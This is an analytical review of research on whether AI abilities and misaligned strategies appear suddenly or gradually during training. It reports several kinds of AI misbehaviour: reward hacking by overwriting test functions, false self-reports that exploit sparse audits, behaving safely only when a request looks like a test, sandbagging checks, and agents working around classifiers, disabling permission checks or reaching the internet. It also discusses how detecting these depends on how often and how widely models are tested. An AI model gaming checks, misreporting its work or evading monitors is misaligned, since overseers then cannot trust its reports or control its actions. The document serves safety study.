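If a researcher gives credit only for perfect answers, the score barely changes while *p* rises from 50% to 80%, then climbs steeply. Counting wrong tokens instead shows steady improvement throughout. A small test can also make a model seem to lack the ability altogether. At *p* = 50%, a model would probably get none of 100 questions right, but about ten of 10,000.

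Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. If the probability a model gives the correct one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its mark on that question goes from 0 to 1, but its squared error (Brier score) falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used far more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed appeared under two scoring rules, perfect match and multiple choice. The researchers also created new "emergent" abilities in image networks by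 choosing a strict enough rule. They claim that some of the reported jumps are artifacts of the scoring, but they don't rule out real ones.

The formula also limits how much of a jump scoring can explain. For a ten-token answer to go from 10% to 90% correct, the error rate per token has to fall from about 21% to 1%, a factor of roughly 20. For a 100-token answer, it has to fall by a similar factor, from 2.3% to 0.1%. If errors halved with each tenfold increase in computation, this improvement would take more than four such increases, whatever the length of the answer. So strict scoring can hide early progress and make an ability seem to appear suddenly, but if a model really goes from 10% to 90% after a single tenfold increase, its error rate per token must also have fallen unusually fast.

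### When only exact success matters

Wei was not convinced. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them even if a smoother measure gives it partial credit. He accepts that such a measure would be very valuable if it could predict when models will get the exact answer, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He and his colleagues had already found that on six emergent tasks the loss improved in small models whose answers were still near chance, but this did not let them predict when the answers would improve. He also shows that some jumps remain when the measure is changed. For example, even the loss has a large kink when models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

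Boaz Barak, who worked on the parity experiments, takes a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak doesn't think this makes the ability a mirage, because many real tasks require every step to be right. He adds that we may not know the steps until a model has solved the task, so an accurate forecast of the loss might not show which tasks the next model will be able to do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly argued in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities are still unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance which measures will jump, or when.

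This reply is a strong one for safety, because a cyberattack that gets nine of its ten steps right may do no harm, so the strict score is closer to what developers need to know. But the work on scoring is still useful to them. If they can list the ten steps, they can test each one separately and predict the overall success rate long before a complete attack has ever worked.

It is hard to know beforehand what to measure. Shah and colleagues admit, against their own argument, that we usually care about the strict measure and that researchers may pick out the smooth one only after they have seen the jump, which would be hindsight bias. They also cite a more encouraging 2024 study by Ruan and others, which used results from many more models to fill the gaps between sizes and could accurately predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. But a method that works on known abilities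 may not help with one that nobody has thought to test.

Whether abilities emerge smoothly is still disputed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a finding by Du and others that abilities emerge when a model's loss in initial training reaches a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures. On this account, ability depends on the model's loss rather than its size. Since loss also falls during a single run, the finding may apply within training too, although comparing different models can't establish that.

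*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also cites a 2024 study by Lu and others, who attribute supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. If they are right, many apparent jumps may have a common cause. The abilities would then be less mysterious, but a sudden gain would be more likely to affect many tasks at once, which the "not too general" condition is meant to exclude.

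### Why training one model of each size can mislead

Researchers usually train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

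At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Across sizes, the results for some individual seeds made the same jump, while those for others followed a nearly straight line.

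For example, suppose a model scores 95% on a test if it has learned an ability and 5% if it hasn't, and the chance of learning it at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly, from 14% to 32%, 50%, 68% and 86%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might well get 5%, 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, and conclude that the ability requires a model of the fourth size, even though 30% of models of the second size would learn it.

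The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so strict scoring did not create them. There was also a real threshold, since no one-layer network could handle the longer sums however wide it was, but some runs succeeded at a smaller size than the one at which most did.

Repeating the full training of a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for their next experiment the researchers took a finished model with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero because they could not answer in the right format. With 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above chance, and with more than 20%, all of them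 scored around chance or better. The loss on the multiple-choice questions also formed separate groups, but the ordinary training loss did not, so a developer watching only the training loss could not have told which group a copy belonged to.

The third experiment comes closer to showing a difference in strategy. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first. "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" under either rule, but the rules give different questions for "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move". On test sentences of this kind, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because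 they had learned the other rule. The larger networks were more consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on chance.

If the same is true of dangerous abilities in large models, finding no such ability in a single small model is weak evidence that other models of that size lack it. If each training run has a 30% chance of producing an ability, there is a 17% chance that five runs will all lack it. But the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny by current standards, and randomising two layers of a finished model may not have the same effect as training a new one from scratch.

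### Jumps in other technologies

Bridges, ships and other older technologies provide a rough base rate for large jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 historical trends for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

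Across 37 trends, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* counts ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, five that produced between ten and a hundred years, and 48 others that were smaller or less certain. These counts probably overstate how common large jumps are, because the researchers mostly investigated cases that already looked discontinuous, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) acknowledges. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started instead from 50 technologies and found 12 apparent big jumps. Its author guessed that a third would survive closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and thought even this might be too high.

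Shah and colleagues explain that large jumps might be rare because a field that attracts a lot of effort splits into many smaller problems. If progress is the sum of 50 equal contributions, doubling one of them raises the total by only 2%. If instead every part has to work, solving one problem just exposes the next bottleneck.

The historical evidence is an imperfect test of their assumption, though. AI Impacts measures jumps against calendar time, which is not part of approximate continuity. A bridge that took far more money and steel than any before it could count as a large jump in the record yet be roughly on trend for its cost. Bridge length is also a narrow measure, closer to a single benchmark than to general capability. The study supports the view that big surprises are uncommon, but does little to show how smoothly AI capabilities depend on computation.

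Some people expect AI to jump in capability because it may cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once, as in the sharp left turn. Shah and colleagues find this the most compelling argument for a jump, but reply that other technologies also have thresholds and still seldom jump. They also note that asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain size, yet average performance with this technique improves smoothly as models grow.

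### Smooth averages, uneven tasks

Overall measures of language models have been much smoother than individual ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Ganguli and others in 2022, who found that a model's total loss falls predictably with size and data while individual tasks often improve abruptly. Shah and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 that found much the same for average benchmark scores:

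- Owen predicted overall scores on two broad benchmarks for models with ten times as much computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.
- Gadre and others predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation of the model they were predicting.
- Ruan and others found that a single combined score, which seems to reflect general competence, rose smoothly as computation grew 100,000-fold.

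Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% on a single task. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Each model used roughly ten times as much computation as its predecessor, or more. On most tasks with a reported jump, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points.

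We should expect a smooth average even if every ability appears abruptly. Imagine 100 tasks, each going from 0% to 100% at a different model size. The average rises one point at a time and looks almost perfectly smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that language modelling really does consist of many discrete skills like these, and that larger networks learn more of them. Smooth averages are therefore good evidence against all abilities jumping at once, but poor evidence about any particular dangerous ability. Even for averages, an error of 20 points could be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that succeeds about half the time.

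Most of these studies also varied only the scale of a model, not how it was used. Shah and colleagues warn that better prompting, or better software around a model, can add capability at little cost. A company can test such improvements before adopting them. But if an outsider finds one that works on a model already in public use, many people could suddenly gain access to abilities that no safety test had covered.

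## Experiments in which a model's strategy changes

Some researchers give a model two ways to get a high score, one of them illegitimate, and record which it uses as training goes on. Others train a model on harmful material in one narrow field and test whether it starts to give harmful answers elsewhere. Both kinds of experiment can show one model changing how it works, which comparisons between models of different sizes can't. They are the most direct evidence about whether strategies change gradually, although most of them use small models.

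### A threshold between agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated settings. In one, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys for everybody, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged and leave it there.

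A made-up example shows how a car can raise the reward, which is the average speed, by not merging. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten then drive at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it never merges, its passenger doesn't arrive, but the other nine cars drive at 30 and the average is 27.

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards. As the networks grew, the true reward (what the designers wanted) fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at a certain size, and the agents on either side of the drop typically behaved in visibly different ways. They also tested three detectors that compare an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

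These drops are differences between separately trained agents. Pan and colleagues made only one comparison over training time, using an Atari game in which the reward put too little weight on flying smoothly. The true reward rose and then fell during training. The misweighted reward was not among the four with a sharp drop across sizes.

### Cheating that fails, stops and comes back

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, recorded a change of strategy step by step. They trained two language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned 3 more. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Wu and Tang labelled the attempts at every training step and found three phases:

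- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many attempts rewrote the tests, but badly. The models wrote new test cases that their own code then failed.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **From about step 25.** The models went back to rewriting the tests, and now replaced the checks with print statements that cannot fail. Successful cheating dominated the rest of the run.

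Both models followed this pattern with each of five random seeds.

This result counts against the argument that training can't produce a competent manipulator because an incompetent one earns too little reward. Clumsy cheating did earn too little here, and training moved away from it, but competent cheating took over about 15 steps later. The failed attempts received no extra reward but also no special penalty, so heavy penalties might have worked better. A developer who tested the models only at step 20 would have found mostly honest work and might have thought the problem had gone away.

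Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase helped the models learn what passes a test, which made their later cheating more effective. They don't test this directly. It's also possible that a few attempts happened to use print statements, earned the full reward, and became more common for that reason alone.

The researchers tested whether the models went back to cheating because solving problems honestly brought so little reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. They then limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, and both models went back to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

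The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain this. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Fifteen compile but fail the tests, and one rewrites the tests and earns a reward of 3.5. The average reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts had solved the problem honestly, its advantage would be only 0.9. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model rarely solves honestly.

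### When cheating takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected a much larger record of 325 runs on LeetCode problems. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, and labelled each of more than 19 million attempts as correct, cheating or other. In most runs the model could cheat by supplying its own version of the function that tested its code, and in the others by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half the attempts cheat.

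In the two-action example, a higher starting rate of cheating led to a shorter plateau. Deng and colleagues cite Jessica Li (2026), who found that the starting rate helps predict when cheating takes over. But in Deng and colleagues' own runs, a model that cheated more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point. They could also shift the timing considerably, using the same starting model, by changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts at each one.

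Cheating began earlier with more attempts per group. If a model cheats successfully once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise fails, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a cheating attempt, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. A lone success also gets a larger advantage in the larger group, 7.9 instead of 3.9. Each attempt counts for less in the larger group's average update, which partly offsets these effects, but the average push towards cheating still roughly doubles.

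Starting with easy problems also made cheating begin earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the hard problems are left for late in training, when few honest solutions compete with cheating. The effect of honest solutions on the advantage is consistent with this explanation.

Chance also affects the onset. Predicting the median onset of five runs from the median of five others with identical settings gave an average error of 24%, and 45% for one ordering of the problems. A developer who trains a model once without trouble therefore can't assume that the model will stay honest for as long in an identical run.

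Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the probability of each kind of behaviour on every problem, and how success on one problem affects the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset in the larger one under eight sets of training conditions. The average error was 11%, but this slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. One set of conditions contributed an error of exactly zero, presumably because cheating never reached half of the attempts before those runs ended. Without that set, the average error is about 13%.

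The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, cheating took about twice as long on average to take over with these orderings as with the four standard ones.

The simulator forecasts when a strategy will change, which researchers studying grokking couldn't do. The forecast doesn't depend on the change being slow, since developers can run the simulator before training starts. But the simulator has to learn from earlier runs on the same problems, in which researchers have already recognised and labelled the cheating, so it can't predict a form of cheating that only the larger model would discover.

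### Strategies learned from examples

A model can also pick up a way of cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file for its answer and another containing the test. It could solve the puzzle, change the puzzle to match an answer it could compute, or edit the test so that everything passed. Training rewarded passing the test, while the researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

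Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 190 of these examples (1.2%) contained cheating, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution and the usual filter keeps every example that passes its test.

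After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Most began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. All three small models they tested began cheating earlier when that share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%.

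The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always edited the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, changed the target number instead. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

For the models that had seen the examples, reinforcement learning mostly changed strategy rather than capability. They had already practised producing cheating answers but rarely gave them before reinforcement learning began. A test of their normal behaviour at that stage would have found almost nothing wrong, but a search of the training data could have found the source of the later cheating.

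### Exploits that depend on the test

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study in which models learned to exploit four flaws in their training. In one experiment, a model had to answer questions and report whether its answers were correct, with only occasional audits. It learned to report that its answers were correct whether or not they were.

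Suppose that each claim of success gets a reward of 1, or −4 if an audit finds it false. If auditors check one claim in ten, a false claim gets an average reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The average stays positive unless they check at least one in five.

The researchers, led by Pin-Yu Chen, found that models came across this exploit by chance, received a reward and then used it more often. In a summarisation task that rewarded overlapping words, by contrast, the exploit earned rewards from the beginning. The researchers also tracked how many steps a new exploit took to become a model's usual approach, though IBM's article gives no figures.

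Another experiment shows why frequent testing might not be enough. Models learned to behave safely when requests were written in the style associated with testing, but unsafely when they were written in the style associated with ordinary use. A developer who wrote every test in formal English could test such a model after each training step and still miss the change.

### Emergent misalignment

Reward hacking, or gaming a score, can also escalate into broader misalignment, including deception. Wu and Tang cite Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) among studies where this happened. But the clearest records of how misalignment spreads come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

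In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. A later version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model's secure-code copy wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun.

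The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights.

Each of these runs lasted about 40 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint roughly every five. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, and then grew sharply. Across the seven affected runs of open models, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. In two runs of the same model, Qwen3-235B, it came at steps 12 and 24.

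A "safe" checkpoint here is one with no statistically significant misalignment, so it may still be slightly misaligned. The researchers scored 720 answers per model on a scale from 0 to 10. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3, an average difference smaller than about 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. A slow rise from 0 to 0.3 would look like no change, and the misalignment would seem to begin only after it passed 0.3.

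The order of events also depended on what the model was learning. When fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average less than 40% of the way through training. Developers could not have stopped any of these runs early enough to avoid misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the model's performance on the task. With insecure code, they could have done so in five of the seven affected runs. Models therefore do not always learn a narrow task first and become misaligned only later.

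In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a smoother relationship when they fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several kinds of harmful data. In most cases, misalignment increased roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment.

This favours gradual growth, but as a function of loss rather than time. In some cases the loss fell very quickly and then levelled off. If the loss halves three times in ten steps and then barely moves, most of the misalignment will appear in those ten steps, even if the curve looks smooth when plotted against loss.

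### A sudden recovery that was mostly an artefact

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to switch a model's behaviour back and forth by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. The results looked dramatic at first. The misaligned model recovered within five steps of safe training, after only 40 examples, and then resisted the second round of risky advice.

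The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The most abrupt change in any of these fine-tuning experiments depended largely on a superficial feature of the data, so it is not good evidence that a model's aims can change in five steps.

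Their scoring could also make changes look more sudden than they were. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. With this cutoff, the reported misalignment rate can rise sharply while the average rating falls steadily. For example, if ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, about 2% of answers score below 30 when the average is 50, 16% when it is 40, 50% when it is 30, and 84% when it is 20.

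Developers have good reason to count the extreme answers, just as they do to score strictly when comparing models of different sizes. But they also need the underlying ratings to judge how fast a model is changing.

### Whether anything inside the model changes first

Edward Turner and others (2025) had reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning, with a matching change inside the network. Rao and colleagues looked for the same signal by comparing the direction in which some of the weights had moved over the previous five steps with their direction over the next five. The two directions agree if the weights are moving in a straight line, and a sharp turn suggests that training has started to build something different.

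The researchers found one sharp turn, near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. They could not time behavioural changes very precisely, because they saved the weights every five steps but tested behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint. Later phases had many turns, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less, so a turn would be of little use to developers as a warning sign. The researchers therefore concluded that this measure does not reliably predict misalignment.

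Wu and Tang had more success with a measure of shortcut-taking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether somebody took an easy but illegitimate route, and used 60 of the pairs to find the average difference in the model's activations. They then scored each coding attempt by how far its activations pointed in the direction of that difference. In a random pair of one cheating and one non-cheating attempt, the cheating attempt scored higher 97% of the time. Similar measures for unrelated qualities such as formality did little better than chance.

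The average shortcut score rose at the same time as the cheating rate, so it can help detect cheating that has already begun. Wu and Tang don't show that it could have been used at step 20 to predict that cheating was about to return. The failed attempts in the first ten steps were an earlier and more obvious warning.

Before fine-tuning a model on bad advice, Zhang and colleagues recorded its activations on test questions and used them to predict how harmful its answers would be after the training. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. They could help a developer choose test questions, but not decide when to run the tests.

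Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2025), who detected emergent misalignment during training by comparing the changes in a model's weights with a known misalignment direction. So far this evidence comes only from models with about seven billion weights.

### How testing affects the apparent speed

The experiments differ so much in length and in how often the researchers tested behaviour that their step counts are hard to compare directly.

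| Study | Change of strategy | Timing | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Merging to blocking | Unknown within a run | Mostly finished agents |
| Wu and Tang | Honest solving to rewriting tests | From about step 25, after some 15 mostly honest steps | Every step |
| Deng and colleagues | Honest solving to cheating | Varies with training conditions and luck | Every step |
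| Khalifa and colleagues | Honest solving to editing tests | Starts within 100 steps in most models | Smoothed curves |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Harmless to harmful answers | After step 8 to 36 of about 40 | About every 5 steps |
| Rao and colleagues | Harmless to harmful answers and back | Sensitive to the length of the training answers | Every 25th checkpoint |

Sparse testing could have made some of these changes look more sudden than they were. Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints were five steps apart, which is an eighth of training. A sharp rise between two checkpoints could be a single jump or five moderate increases, and it's impossible to tell which from their data.

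An abrupt change can also be mistaken for a gradual one. Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their curves with a rolling average. If cheating jumped from 0% to 100% in one step, an average over 20 steps would show a steady climb of five percentage points per step. Averaging several runs that switch at different times has a similar effect.

Even records made at every step may not reveal abrupt changes on individual problems. In most of Deng and colleagues' runs, each step used 16 of 992 problems, so a full pass through the problems took 62 steps. The overall cheating rate could rise gradually while the model's behaviour on any particular problem changed abruptly between one attempt and the next. To check for this, researchers would have to test the same problems after every step, including those not in the batch.

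Overall, the evidence best fits rapid transitions. Wu and Tang's models changed direction twice within about 25 steps, far too fast for a developer who tests every 1,000 steps to catch. None of the experiments shows a model going from almost never cheating to almost always cheating in a single step. But whether the change takes one step or many matters less when runs are this short. If cheating rises from 10% to 90% in 15 steps, each step adds more than five percentage points on average, so a few steps are enough to make an occasional fault common.

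In some experiments, a weak but visible form of the new strategy also appeared before the main change. Wu and Tang's models cheated unskillfully at first and improved later, and in many of Deng and colleagues' runs, cheating was rare before it spread. This is partly because reinforcement learning can reward an action only after the model has tried it. A planner that waits until deception is worthwhile would show no such early signs, and none of these experiments included a model known to be waiting in this way.

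## What checks during frontier training can show

Most of the networks in these experiments were small or went through only a short round of fine-tuning. The companies that train the largest models also save checkpoints and test some of them before training ends. Their public reports describe what the companies look for in fair detail, but give much less information about how quickly a model's behaviour changed during training.

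### Tests on partly trained models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic takes snapshots of the model at various points in training, but unless it notes otherwise, the results in the card come from the final ones. Readers can therefore compare the finished model with earlier releases, but mostly not with its own earlier snapshots.

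Anthropic also examined partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of its check for sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous capabilities, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final one, and a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Another model graded the transcripts, a researcher read the suspicious ones, and they found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. Anthropic also manually reviewed cases where a score had fallen a lot from one checkpoint to a later one. A score would fall this way if a model started hiding a skill it had already shown, but not if it started hiding the skill before any test had detected it.

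Checkpoints can also show whether a behaviour lasts. In one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found indirect ways to make changes that it should have refused. Anthropic reported that this "persisted across multiple evaluation checkpoints" (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.5*). The behaviour therefore lasted, unlike the oddities in the unusual Pythia checkpoints, but its persistence doesn't show when it began or how fast it spread.

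Public rules used to set the spacing of tests. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum summary of OpenAI's early safety policy, says the company promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's strategy at the time. It argued that in-context learning had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so some other risky change might need only a threefold increase or less. Even doubling may be too coarse, since induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is exactly one doubling.

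A doubling rule also leaves its longest gap at the end of the run. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the last two tests fall halfway through and at the finish. On the earlier two-action curve, the model would cheat 0.2% of the time at the halfway test and 90% of the time at the final test.

OpenAI now keeps a much finer record. *How we measure alignment* explains that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. A record like this for a frontier model is the evidence most needed in the dispute over gradual change.

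Some outsiders will see such records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, will receive selected training checkpoints and records of interventions, and will assess the claim that training did not incentivise subversion. It plans to publish two reports, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work on monitoring training runs.

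### What makes a developer stop a run

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* traces the company's concern to the July incident in which its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and gathered evidence from smaller-scale training first. That is sensible, but comparisons across model sizes suggest that a smaller run may not always reveal what a larger one would learn.

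Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule for stopping activity during a run. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol model. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

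An hour is much shorter than the usual gap between checkpoint tests, but a model may change strategy in less time than that. If a training step takes two minutes, an hour covers 30 steps. Wu and Tang's coding models cheated clumsily, then behaved honestly for about 15 steps, then cheated competently. Stopping training at the first alert may therefore be too late to keep a new behaviour from becoming common, although it can still limit what the model does with that behaviour.

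In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Full safety cases are evidence-based arguments about risk, used in fields such as aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend a live monitor that can automatically pause a run, thresholds that block further progress, and attacks on the company's own sandboxes using checkpoints from frontier runs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review both before a model moves from research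 to internal use and before its public release.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict these checks are. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that the public learns nothing even if OpenAI follows its review process perfectly, because the company has never published the standard its reviewers apply.

The stops of 2026 are also weak evidence about the speed of change. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and had more often gone beyond what users authorised, according to press reports quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently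 Aligned*. Neither account mentions when in training the behaviour arose. The stops don't show that it arose suddenly, because a single alarming event is easier to notice and act on than a slow rise in how often a behaviour occurs.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each test task, independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance requires roughly 3/*p* tasks, which is about 300 for a rate of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, all in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of detecting the behavior.

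If the 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6 were split evenly between the four snapshots, each snapshot contributed 250. By the same arithmetic, finding nothing in 250 transcripts is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 1.2%.

For the two-action curve, we can use a test's size to calculate how much warning it gives. We define the warning as the time from when a single test has a 95% chance of detecting the cheating to when the model cheats 90% of the time.

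| Tasks per test | Lowest rate it reliably notices | Steps of warning | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,215 | 12% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2,230 | 22% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5,250 | 51% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,260 | 100% |

Doubling the number of test tasks nearly doubles the warning time while the cheating rate *p* is low, because the time left before cheating takes over and the number of tasks needed to detect it are both roughly proportional to 1/*p*. But this depends on the training rule. With natural policy gradient, the whole change takes 91 steps. A test that detects cheating at a rate of 1% gives 68 steps of warning, or 75% of the run, and using ten times as many tasks adds only 23 more.

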